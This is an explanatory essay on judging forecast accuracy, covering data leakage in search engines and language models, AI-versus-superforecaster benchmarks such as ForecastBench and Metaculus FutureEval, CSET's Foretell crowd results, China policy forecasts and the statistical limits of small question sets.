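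Documents can change after the date they carry. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, restricting the results to the first nine months of the year. They found a page dated January 14 that mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Search results can mislead even when the pages are accurately dated, because today's search engines rank old pages using what people have learned since. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began. A search for early Chinese AI policy could similarly put the 2015 "Internet Plus" paper at the top, although AI was only a small part of it. Researchers can avoid much of both problems by saving dated copies of documents and searching them with simple word matching.

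Language models are the hardest forecasters to score, because their training data may include the outcome. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but that doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an October 2023 cutoff when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and the answer was that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They admit that this might have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a November visit.

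Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work reliably, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models are poor at judging when they learned something. The paper instead splits a model's reasoning into separate claims, dates each one and counts only the verified ones towards the forecast. A stricter rule is to use only models released before the event. For the "AI+" opinions, that means a model from before August 2025, which would be much weaker than current ones, and for China's 2017 AI plan, no suitable model exists. Knowledge of later events also affects studies that use a current model only to label old documents, because the model may label a 2015 paragraph important only because its training data covers what came next.

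### Models against the best human forecasters

Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids most of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute does this continuously with ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms and half from datasets such as economic statistics.

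The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute expected models to catch up in late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several already had by July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

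The human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. The superforecasters answered different questions from the latest models, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that improving models were being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute had already acknowledged the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

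For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares forecasters' scores on these questions with the score for repeating that price. On August 11, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, on a scale where always answering 50 percent gives about 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for running so many tests. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Anyone who sells forecasts based on official text should also compare them with market prices, because a forecast that is less accurate than the price on a public market adds nothing.

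Metaculus runs a separate contest in which bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, reported that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a draw. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so choosing good forecasters works better than averaging many weak ones.

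These results probably carry over to ordinary policy questions, but only about 5 percent of the questions in ForecastBench's original pool were about politics and governance. More than half were about security and defence, mostly drawn from a database of armed conflicts. Forecasting from documents also often involves conditional questions, such as how likely a law is to pass if the State Council lists it. Alexander reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in tests about a year earlier, and that experts still rated AI systems below top superforecasters.

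Alexander also found that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Governments react to such advances, as China did after ChatGPT, so a policy forecaster can interpret every official document correctly and still miss a rule made in response to an unexpected model.

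### What crowds have shown about technology policy

CSET started Foretell in 2020 to see whether crowds could help with technology and security policy. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) set out the approach and linked near-term measures to broader scenarios for 2025.

CSET later scored the crowd's forecasts on 16 measures with known results. For each measure, a program extended the historical trend, and researchers compared this projection and the crowd's forecast with what happened. For US-China trade in 2020, the trend projection was $635 billion, the crowd's forecast was $510 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion. To compare errors across measures such as trade and job adverts, the researchers divided each error by the width of the trend's 95 percent confidence interval, which was $151 billion for trade. The crowd's error was therefore 50/151, or 0.3, and the trend's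 was 75/151, or 0.5.

Across the 16 measures, the crowd's average error was 0.28 and the trend's was 0.54. The crowd was more accurate than the trend on nine measures, less accurate on two and tied on five. It beat the trend on the value of the Defense Department's AI contracts and tied on AI grants. But about a third of its total advantage came from one measure, the share of software jobs that allowed remote work, which jumped during the pandemic. On some questions, forecasters could have seen part of the data before answering, though CSET checked the riskiest cases and found that seeing it made no material difference.

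Foretell became part of INFER in January 2022, and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed. It left an archive of 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions. Some of the questions concern AI policy, including the one on American AI regulation.

No group seems to have published a score for AI policy forecasts alone, let alone for those based on official documents. The closest is an older Metaculus analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, which covered laws and export bans as well as technical progress. The crowd's Brier score was 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. Metaculus also has a series of 45 questions on AI in China, some about policy, but apparently no separate score for that series.

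Specialists on China mostly publish forecasts in forms that are harder to score. SinoInsider's *China 2025 Outlook Review* (2026) says that 27 of the consultancy's 32 predictions (84.4 percent) came true. But SinoInsider judged the results itself and gave no probabilities, and some predictions were fairly safe, such as one that the Party wouldn't greatly change its propaganda about Xi. MERICS's *China Forecast 2026* (2025) asked 766 experts and observers how likely various events were, but they answered in words. If one person means 60 percent by "likely" and another means 90 percent, their squared errors for an event that happens are 0.16 and 0.01, but a scorer who sees only the word can't tell which score to give each person.

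### How many forecasts are enough?

Luck has a large effect on scores, even with 64 questions. When Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd answering its AI questions, the crowd scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. Rankings based on fewer questions are even less reliable. On an old AI leaderboard from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, 11 of the top 15 people had answered only one question.

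Major policy shifts are rarer still. In the earlier example, 20 years of quarterly readings would contain about four. An indicator with a true hit rate of 60 percent would catch two or fewer of those four about half the time, giving it an observed hit rate of 50 percent or less. Its Brier score was also only 0.005 a quarter better than that of the plain base rate. With average luck, that advantage would take about 520 quarters, or 130 years, to become statistically significant.

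Forecasters can get results sooner by predicting smaller events, such as which ministries will publish plans, whether a draft rule will be softened or which of the State Council's listed bills will reach the legislature. China's 31 provincial-level governments provide many more cases, but forecasting whether each one will copy the same central policy is close to making a single forecast, because Beijing's decision affects them all.

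Paleka and colleagues describe how an ambitious forecaster can exploit questions whose answers depend on the same event. Before the 2024 American election, an honest forecaster would have averaged over both possible winners when answering questions about 2025. One who assumed a Republican victory would have done very well on dozens of questions because of one lucky guess. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts from different dates, so that the same election or leadership decision can't determine most of the answers in every period.
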